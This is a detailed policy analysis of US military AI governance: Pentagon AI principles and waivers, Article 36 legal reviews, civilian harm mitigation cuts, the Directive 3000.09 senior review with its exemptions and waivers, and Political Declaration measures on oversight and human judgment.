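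Trump's memorandum lists its own qualities for AI, which only partly overlap with the five principles. "Reliability" is on both lists. "Controllability" means being able to monitor and correct a system, which is close to the governable principle. "Robustness" means maintaining performance even outside the conditions a system was designed for, which is a stricter test than the reliable principle because that principle covers only defined uses. "Steerability" means being able to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. The list has no counterpart to the traceable principle. The memorandum prohibits AI that would "embed ideological bias" but does not mention unintended bias.

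A more immediate threat is that the Pentagon can waive the principles without repealing them. The January memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles rest on a secretary's memorandum and a department directive, so the board can apparently waive them for a particular project. The January memorandum also requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, and directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

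The Pentagon also has few people to apply the principles. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. At that point the department counted 378 uses of AI. In August 2025, the Pentagon had moved the CDAO itself down a level, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. GAO recommended that the CDAO address its staffing needs and define members' roles and how often they meet in the forum where Pentagon organizations are supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI.

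GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for four projects said that none of the project's requirements matched the six tenets, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition, where an unnoticed error could kill people. More than six years after Esper signed the principles, some Pentagon teams were building AI without turning the department's responsible AI policy into project requirements, though ten selected projects cannot show how common such gaps are across all 378.

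## Legal reviews and the protection of civilians

The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles do not cover legal duties, which are set out in other documents. Measure B includes these duties in the Declaration. Under its first sentence, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that their use of military AI is consistent with "their respective obligations under international law". The second sentence is much weaker, as it calls on states only to "consider" how AI could help them apply humanitarian law and protect civilians.

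### How a legal review works

In a legal review, a lawyer examines whether a weapon, or its intended use, is consistent with international law. The main treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Means of warfare are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Methods are ways of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms.

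Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets out the basic steps. The reviewer checks that Article 36 applies, then looks for a specific rule that bans or restricts the item. If there is none, the reviewer turns to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A committee or a single official can conduct the review. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review, whatever the seller or another government has concluded.

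A legal review can approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Buchan gives the hypothetical example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist based on these results. Commanders still have to judge each attack, including whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

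AI complicates legal reviews because a reviewer has to foresee what the system will do. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain how a neural network achieved its good test results, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, add that private developers hold much of the information a reviewer needs and may withhold it from the state to protect trade secrets or because they fear liability. A reviewer who remains unsatisfied can reject the system or restrict it to defensive use, predictable surroundings or direct human control.

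A legal review does not check whether a weapon meets the rest of the Declaration. Buchan notes that Article 36 does not require an ethical review. Such a review would cover, for example, principles on responsible military AI, for which Buchan cites the Declaration. A weapon could therefore pass its legal review even if its developers had kept none of the auditable documentation that measure F calls for.

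### Why the United States reviews weapons

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I and "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", which would bind non-parties too. It still reviews weapons as a matter of Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in answers to a questionnaire, that an authorized attorney must review each intended purchase of a weapon. The attorney checks it against domestic law and the country's international obligations, including arms control and the law of war.

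The United States reviews new weapons even though it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires such reviews. It must still obey customary law and the treaties it has joined, and a review can catch an unlawful weapon before anyone uses it. Treating reviews as policy leaves the Pentagon free to change how it conducts them without violating Article 36.

Some lawyers think the four Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States, require legal reviews. Their common Article 1 obliges states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. The ICRC and Buchan also derive a duty to review from this article, but Buchan considers it narrower than the duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, because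 it would require a review only before fielding and only for compliance with humanitarian law.

The general American policy is in DoD Directive 2311.01, on the department's law of war program. The directive dates from July 2020 and remains on the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense applies this policy to autonomy by requiring the armed services to have lawyers review the purchase or modification of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These reviews must cover all applicable domestic and international law.

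Weapons that need the senior review go through two legal reviews. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding, both in coordination with the department's general counsel. In the preliminary review, they can examine the design and intended use while changes are still fairly easy to make. By the full review, they should also have test results. Measure B does not specify these two stages or any other timetable for legal reviews.

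### "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews"

The February 2023 version, as Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced it, called for "effective steps" to ensure that states' AI "will only be used" lawfully. The final text changes "effective" to "appropriate" and drops "only". Dropping "only" matters little, because a state that uses a system unlawfully even once has not used it consistently with its obligations. The change to "appropriate" matters more, because a government can defend almost any sensible step as appropriate even if it doesn't work.

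On a plain reading, "such as" also makes legal reviews optional. A state could skip them, give its troops a course on the law of war and say that it had taken an appropriate step. Steene and Jenks confirm that reviews are only "one example". They say, in effect, that training and mechanisms for reporting violations are also valid steps, and cite Directive 2311.01, which provides for them. But they do not say whether training would be enough without a review.

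Some flexibility is reasonable because Measure B covers payroll software as well as missiles, and a full legal review of every accounting tool would waste lawyers' time. Goussac and Liivoja call legal reviews "essential but insufficient", partly because the lawfulness of many AI systems depends more on how forces use them than on their design, which supports Steene and Jenks's emphasis on training.

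For weapons, however, the other steps are poor substitutes for a legal review. A reporting mechanism is used only after someone suspects a violation. Training can teach a crew to use a lawful weapon properly, but it can't fix a weapon that is unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the crew may never have seen the test results that would reveal the problem. The drafters could have called for legal reviews of weapons and left the steps for other AI open, but they used one phrase for both, which made the measure weakest for weapons, where a review matters most.

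The words "their respective obligations" mean that the same software can be subject to different legal tests in different countries. Suppose two endorsing states use AI to monitor everyone in an occupied city. If only one is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, its reviewers have to consider the European Court of Human Rights' strict test for mass surveillance. The other state's reviewers do not, although they may have other human rights duties to consider. Lawyers also disagree about how far the right to privacy applies abroad and in wartime, and Measure B does not settle such disputes.

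### Software that recommends targets

Buchan's test case is the targeting software Israel used in the war that began in 2023. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, and Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Human analysts vet the suggestions, and officers make the final decision. Buchan nevertheless classifies both systems as means of warfare, because they inform targeting and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

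On this view, a party to Additional Protocol I would have to review a system like Lavender or Maven before adopting it. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party. American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, not of means of warfare in general. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that puts boxes around possible targets on a screen does not fit that description, so Pentagon lawyers could conclude that no review is necessary. Similar software inside a missile might need one. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, say that a review of a missile system must take account of its targeting sensor.

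Measure B is not limited to weapons, so an endorsing state that uses Maven should take appropriate steps, but it can choose which ones. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by Goussac and Liivoja, offers a way to choose. It endorses a "functional approach", in which lawyers ask whether international law regulates anything the software does. International law clearly regulates identifying people to attack, but it does not normally regulate calculating salaries. This approach suits the Declaration better than debating what counts as a "weapon".

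### Systems that change after review

A review normally takes place at a fixed point, but developers may retrain or update an AI system many times after that. States and scholars disagree about when a changed system needs another review. Britain's published position is that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a new review. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons from inception through to service. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a "material" change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack an enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count.

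Retraining is harder to classify than either example. Suppose engineers retrain an image-recognition program to find a new type of truck, and it starts to mistake more ambulances for military vehicles. Its function is the same, but the error rates the lawyer relied on to approve it are out of date. That should count as a material change, since the original conditions of use may no longer protect civilians. But nobody will know the change is material until someone tests the new version, so the legal review depends on the retesting that measure I calls for.

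Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of any "modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, with no exception for small ones. It does not define the term, and it is unclear whether a weapon that continues to learn in the field is being modified. But officials must repeat the senior review only if the new version differs substantially from the approved one.

Combat adds time pressure. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed in May 2025, in which an enemy uses deception to evade autonomous targeting systems. The weapons' users need to modify them quickly but are legally obliged to review the modifications. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance, with limits on error rates. The institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests learning from reviews of cyber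 weapons, which also evolve.

Measure B does not mention updates. However, it is about how states *will use* their AI, so a review of a version no longer in service is weak evidence of compliance.

### States with no review procedure

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. SIPRI (2017) found that "only a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal mechanism. Its survey described nine, six in continental Europe and the others in Britain, New Zealand and the United States. Both figures are old and count only known procedures, so they may miss states that review weapons in secret.

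Even so, the gap must extend to some of the states that endorsed the Declaration. Steene and Jenks report that 32 had done so by 1 November 2023. If the estimate still held then, at least 13 of them had no publicly known practice of reviewing weapons, even if every state with such a practice had endorsed.

A party to the protocol that never reviews its new weapons violates Article 36, but it does not necessarily fall short of measure B. The measure concerns whether states use AI lawfully, while Article 36 requires them to examine weapons beforehand. A government without a review procedure could still claim to meet the measure by citing its training program and the words "such as". If it buys a targeting system from abroad, it may have only the seller's assurance that the system is lawful, and under Article 36 that assurance cannot replace its own review.

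Starting a basic review procedure need not be expensive, since Article 36 allows a single official to conduct reviews. Finding someone who understands both the law and the technology is harder. Governments have begun to share what they know. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Australia convened expert meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and officials at the 2025 meeting in Geneva described how their countries carry out reviews.

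Outsiders can rarely check the quality of legal reviews because states usually keep them confidential. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that governments could publish how, when and against which standards they review AI without revealing the results. In the Political Declaration, states pledge to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. A description of the review process would be an obvious choice, but the pledge does not require one.

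### What it means to "consider" protecting civilians

A state can satisfy the second sentence of measure B by considering the matter and deciding to do nothing, and it does not have to record its reasons. The sentence is still unusual because it is about using AI to do good, while the other measures are about preventing AI from doing harm. Steene and Jenks read it as an invitation to protect civilians "in addition to what the law of armed conflict requires". Their reading fits the words about protecting civilians better than the words about implementing humanitarian law, which concern duties states already have.

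Whether AI protects civilians in practice is disputed. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey 2025) reports proponents' view that it promises more accurate operations and better compliance with humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2026) counters that militaries are using AI to attack at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions impossible, and that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets has no excuse for skipping the checks. Both views could be right, because software that finds people sheltering in a building helps them only if someone has time to look at the result and call off the strike.

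### The Pentagon's civilian harm program

The Pentagon had a program well suited to this work, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the secretary of defense signed in August 2022 after news reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Just Security describes more than 100 planned actions over four years, including specialist teams at the military's combatant commands. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (Department of Defense, *Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence*). Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, writes that the strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. AI could plausibly help with this mapping.

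Soon after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the program. They advised him to keep it, but he cut it anyway, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In March 2025, Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* reported that staff of the policy office and the Center had learned that both would close. That May, the department asked Congress to repeal the program's legal basis, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

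The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in May 2026 that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, although Hegseth had never announced a decision on the proposals to change it (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that the service was breaking the law by defunding the work. A former head of harm assessments at the Center called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

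The Center survived, but with a tiny staff. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that more than 30 people had been forced out and that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents. These included the strike on the girls' school in Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

None of this clearly breaches measure B. The program was not an AI project, and the Pentagon can consider using AI to protect civilians without it. The loss of information is more serious for the measure's second sentence. In May, The Intercept reported the inspector general's finding that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. On the day the report came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Without reliable records of harm, officials can't tell whether strikes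 planned with AI kill fewer civilians than other strikes.

The Pentagon still publishes some figures on civilian deaths. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Defense One reported in August 2026 that the backlash against civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the program. The following month, a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters. The United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

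## Oversight by senior officials

Measure C asks states to have senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications", including but not limited to weapon systems. Lawyers can say whether a government may legally use a weapon, but these officials must judge whether fielding it is a good idea. The measure draws on the senior review in Directive 3000.09, in which top Pentagon officials approve certain autonomous weapons. The review has named decision-makers, fixed stages and a list of checks, none of which appear in the measure.

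### What counts as high-consequence

The Declaration does not define "high-consequence applications" or give any example besides weapons. Software that recommends targets should qualify on any reading and software that books travel should not, but many systems fall in between. If a program that predicts when helicopter parts will wear out misses a fault, the crew could die. A program that ranks officers for promotion could, over the years, change who commands an army. A state could measure consequences by lives, money or the risk of starting a war, and each choice would be consistent with the text.

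The word "applications" helps a little, because it ties the label to the software's use. The same image-recognition program may be harmless when used to count trucks in a state's own depot but dangerous when used to find trucks to bomb. A ministry therefore has to review a program's classification whenever its use changes.

"Senior officials" could mean a minister, a general or the head of a purchasing office. Steene and Jenks expect these officials "to go beyond general oversight of the defense establishment" and to look at the development and deployment of AI in particular. On that reading, a minister can't claim to oversee a targeting program merely by running the ministry. The measure itself requires only that officials oversee AI "effectively" and "appropriately." "Effectively" should rule out signing a file without reading it, and "appropriately" lets each state decide how much attention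 is enough.

The phrase "such weapon systems" refers back to nothing, because the Declaration does not mention weapon systems before measure C. The February 2023 version ended in plain "weapon systems", and the drafters added "such" later. This may have been a slip, or they may have meant weapons that contain high-consequence AI, in line with measure E's "weapon systems incorporating such capabilities". The second reading would narrow the measure. The February wording treated any weapon with AI as high-consequence, but on that reading of the final wording, a state could argue that an AI feature which only tracks a gun's remaining ammunition needs no senior oversight. Steene and Jenks do not explain "such".

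Measure C also covers only development and deployment, not use. Measures B, E and G govern how forces use AI but give senior officials no task. Suppose a headquarters installs a program to plan its own supply convoys and later starts using it to find enemy convoys. Nobody has developed anything new, and a state could say that nobody has deployed anything new either. For weapons, the Directive addresses this problem by requiring commanders to use each one in ways consistent with its approval.

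### Two approvals, seven checks each

An autonomous weapon that needs the senior review must be approved twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. All three officials in each review must approve the weapon.

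Scharre (2023) explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that the switch resulted from a Pentagon reorganization. In 2018, the Pentagon split a single under secretary's office into two, one for research and one for acquisition, and the 2023 Directive divided the original office's part in the review between them. Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 Directive.

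Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon moves from proving a technology to engineering a product. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier and need no senior review. In 2023, Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it, so a program can't avoid the review by calling a weapon sent into combat a prototype.

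The Department of Defense requires the officials to verify seven things at each stage. Five subjects come up both times, and each stage adds two of its own:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that users can exercise this judgment and use the weapon carefully and lawfully |
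| Failures | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Safety and security features are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI policy | Plans exist to comply with the five principles and the Responsible AI Pathway | Deployment and use will comply |
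| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attack within intended limits, or else break off or request input | No separate check |
| Non-targets | Design and planned use account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target | No separate check |
| Training | No separate check | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and crews and commanders use them |
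| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |

The officials thus judge mostly designs and plans before formal development, and mostly evidence before fielding. Scharre calls the check on non-targets an important addition, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Oddly, the review before fielding doesn't include this check, even though the officials have test results by then. Those results will probably reveal any risk to non-targets anyway, but nobody has to sign off on that risk separately.

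None of the checks sets a numerical threshold, so approval rests on the judgment of three people. The planned tests must meet a "sufficient standard", which depends on how bad an unintended engagement would be. The 2023 Directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and Scharre expects those thresholds to help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

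The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group gathers the information those three need, but it can't approve or reject anything. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Horowitz as saying that senior reviewers are still "ultimately making the call". Scharre describes the group's broad membership as a typical way to give every interested part of the Pentagon a voice.

### Weapons that skip the review

Four kinds of weapon need only the approvals that any weapon needs:

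- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels and select only materiel
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which would probably include a jammer that disables drones

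The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, may be the loosest. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defense and, if it wandered near enemy tanks, could fight them. It could not target humans, but tanks usually have humans inside. Scharre adds that only the defense of crewed platforms and bases is limited to sudden or massed attacks. The robot dog would still need a supervisor able to stop it before it did unacceptable damage.

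The 2023 text also lets a person supervise a defensive weapon remotely. Scharre points out that people next to a weapon can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. According to Breaking Defense, a weapon may now keep firing when the network fails and no supervisor is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. Breaking Defense's interpretation is debatable, because a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets an operator intervene in time, and an operator with no connection can't. The Directive does not settle what should happen if the link fails during an attack.

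The armed services and defense agencies decide, at least initially, whether to submit a weapon for review. Since 2023, the Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to make them document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check, so that no weapon "slips through the cracks". The working group gives advice on exemptions only when a service or agency asks, so a service that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt may never learn of the mistake.

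### Modified weapons and urgent waivers

A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both stages again if it falls outside the original approval. The 2023 Directive lists five kinds of substantial change that can make this necessary: changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, and expected enemy countermeasures. An ordinary weapon that gains an autonomous mode also needs the review unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch thinks these rules could answer critics who complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

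How often the officials must review a weapon again depends on how broadly they worded their first approval. If they approved a munition for attacking air-defense radars in general, engineers could probably add a new radar model without asking again, but if the approval listed three models, adding a fourth might require a new review. The rule covers only modified weapons. If an enemy introduces a new decoy and the weapon stays the same, the three officials don't have to review it again, although the monitoring they checked before fielding should pick up the problem.

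In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive every check at both stages of the senior review. The Directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterward. Its general rules on testing still apply under a waiver. Scharre calls the waiver an "escape clause" and notes that the 2023 text made it easier to request. The 2012 text listed three officials who could ask for a waiver, joined by "and". The new one lists four, joined by "or", so in theory one of them can now ask even if the others object.

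Congress has since required the secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so it will still apply after the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026. But it would achieve little if the new text dropped the senior review, because officials would have no review to waive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to report a waiver from its Barrier Removal Board, which has a separate power to set aside requirements that are not in statute.

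### Four systems and the flow chart

The 2023 Directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs the review. If an earlier approval still applies, or the weapon falls under one of the four exemptions, the program can go ahead under the normal purchasing rules. Otherwise the weapon goes to the three officials, who either approve it or stop it.

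A gun on a crewed warship that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises is autonomous, but it is exempt from the review because it defends a crewed platform against equipment. It would still be exempt if the Navy moved it to an uncrewed vessel, although the 2012 text would have required senior approval for that. If the Navy used it to select swimmers near the hull as targets, the gun would need the review, because swimmers are people, not equipment.

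A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, so it is also exempt from the review. It needs the review if engineers add a mode in which the missile selects which aircraft to attack, even if pilots rarely use that mode.

A munition that patrols an area and attacks any enemy radar it detects must go through the review. It is autonomous because its operator has not chosen a particular radar. The exemptions for attacks on equipment, such as radars, cover only supervised defense and non-lethal force, and this munition searches for radars to destroy.

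Software that recommends targets does not need the review, since it is at most a semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after Trump ordered the rewrite, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the new Directive adopted that definition, some targeting software could need the senior officials' review. The change would probably not cover software that only gives advice, unless the Pentagon also redefined what it means for a person to select a target.

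Measure C sorts the same four systems differently, by whether they contain AI and how serious the consequences are rather than by who selects the target. The gun, the missile and the munition can all kill people if they go wrong, so each should count as high-consequence, but they may not all contain AI. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored list may follow fixed rules that a state does not regard as AI. It would then need two senior approvals under the Directive and none under the Declaration. A missile whose seeker recognizes aircraft with a trained neural network would be exempt from the Directive's senior review but covered by measure C.

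The targeting software is the clearest case for measure C. It relies on AI, the measure is not limited to weapons, and a flaw in the software could affect thousands of recommendations. When a small staff approves targets at the speed Maven allows, a state would have a weak case for saying that a human decision before each strike keeps the consequences low. The United States may well oversee Maven at a senior level in other ways, but it can't cite the senior review, the only example Steene and Jenks give, as evidence that it does.

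Measure C has no exemptions and no waiver for emergencies. Read literally, it requires some senior oversight even for a missile-defense gun, if the gun uses AI with high-consequence applications. But one informed decision by one senior official might be enough, and even waiving the American review requires a decision by the deputy secretary of defense.

### What is known about the review in practice

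The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly named any weapon that has gone through the senior review. In March 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo" it. Human Rights Watch quotes a similar finding from a Congressional Research Service primer first published that month. According to the primer, no weapon was known to have gone through the review, as the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

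The spokesperson's statement concerned only weapons that were *required* to undergo the review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or any program that did had received a waiver. It is also possible that some programs should have applied and didn't. According to Scharre, nothing in the purchasing process under the 2012 text made officials consider whether a weapon needed the review.

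In 2023 the Pentagon became less open. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January, five days after the new Directive took effect, an official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a spokesperson also refused that year to discuss any particular weapon, had nothing to add about systems that had been through the review or were going through it, and gave no explicit reason.

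One senior official said slightly more that August, telling DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. This is weak evidence that at least one weapon had entered the review by then, because the official could have meant preparatory work, such as setting up the working group.

Little has become public since. In June 2026, DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 update of its primer explains the review but names no weapon that has undergone it. The update also drops the earlier statement that no weapon was known to have done so, which could reflect new information or ordinary editing. The primer notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing, or has developed, lethal autonomous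 weapons.

Congress should know more than the public about the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, because the law requires the Pentagon to send the defense committees a comprehensive report on both every year through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2026 provision on waivers requires these reports to cover legal reviews as well. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, see the reporting requirement and the waiver provision as part of a series of efforts by Congress to find out whether and how the Pentagon applies the Directive.

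### The dispute over the waiver and the secrecy

Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It objects to the waiver because the Directive contains no ban. The Directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, and the deputy secretary can waive that safeguard in urgent cases. The group argues that outsiders need information to monitor the policy and hold officials to it. It also wants to know who decides when a weapon needs the review.

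Others put more weight on the clearer procedure. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers", who now know which criteria they must satisfy. Scharre said it put in place the mechanics for carrying out the reviews. Human Rights Watch concedes that the more specific procedures may speed up the development of autonomous weapons. The disagreement is about whether that is welcome. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the Directive is "not a policy of self-restraint".

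The clearer procedure improves oversight because program managers are less likely to miss a review when they know it exists and where to apply. But it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. The flow chart shows what happens to weapons that fail the review, but the public can't tell whether any weapon has ever failed. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details of individual weapons secret, since they could help an enemy, but yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers would reveal much less. Without those totals, other endorsing states can copy the American procedure but can't judge whether it meets measure C's standard of overseeing AI "effectively".

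## Care, training and human judgment

After senior officials approve an AI system, its safety still depends partly on the people who work with it. Under measure E, these people should take "appropriate care", and under measure G, states should train them well enough to judge when to use a system. Unlike the Declaration, Directive 3000.09 also requires engineers to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

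Suppose a drone searches for enemy artillery. Its operator shows care by checking the map for hospitals before launching it. She has learned in training that the software mistakes farm machinery for guns when the sun is low, so she waits until noon. If the designers also let her confine the search to a few square kilometers, she can keep the drone away from farms; otherwise, she can only decide whether to launch it.

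### Appropriate care

Under measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise appropriate care in the development, deployment and use of military AI. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure uses the word "relevant" because different people build, install and operate each system. They add that in armed conflict, care includes obeying the law of war. They give no comparable standard for office software such as payroll programs, where appropriate care presumably means ordinary professional diligence.

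The Directive's rule on care covers people who authorize, direct or operate weapons. Measure E also covers developers, but it is unclear which ones. It refers only to "personnel", whereas measure F refers to "defense personnel", so measure E could include the private contractors who write much of the software. Steene and Jenks, however, use the phrase "military or defense personnel". A state that follows their wording could leave out its suppliers' engineers, who may know a model's weaknesses best.

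Care is also hard to check. A state can show little more than its written rules until an accident happens, when investigators can ask whether an operator took the precautions a competent colleague would have taken.

### The phrase that the drafters removed

The February 2023 version, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced, called for appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The final text omits that phrase but keeps the rest of the sentence.

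The statement on nuclear weapons was also removed, so none of the ten measures in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains the word "human". The word still appears in the definitions and in the opening paragraph, which refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control".

The deleted words were weaker than the Directive's. They applied to all military AI, although Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* presented them as a rule for AI weapons. They described how people should behave, but did not mention the use of force or require any particular design. In this they resembled the Pentagon's "responsible" principle, which pairs judgment with care.

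American officials do not appear to have explained the deletion in public. Steene and Jenks discuss measure E without mentioning the deletion. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words, but does not discuss this one. He says the nuclear provision was deleted because many governments thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. That reason does not apply to human judgment in general. In *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, a January 2024 CSIS interview, Michael Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, described what endorsing states sign up to, mentioning humanitarian law, testing and good governance but not human judgment.

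The drafters may have left the words out as redundant, since measure G already calls for "context-informed judgments". Or some governments may have objected to them because "human judgment" is the American alternative to "human control", the more common term in international talks. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official said several references to "control" were removed from the 2023 Directive because the term had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". But the Directive kept "judgment", so this does not explain why the Declaration omits the words.

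### Judgment, control and the loop

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, which ensures accountability and compliance with the law. Horowitz says this decision can come well before the weapon finds its target. He had left the Pentagon when he published the paper, so this is a well-informed reading rather than official policy.

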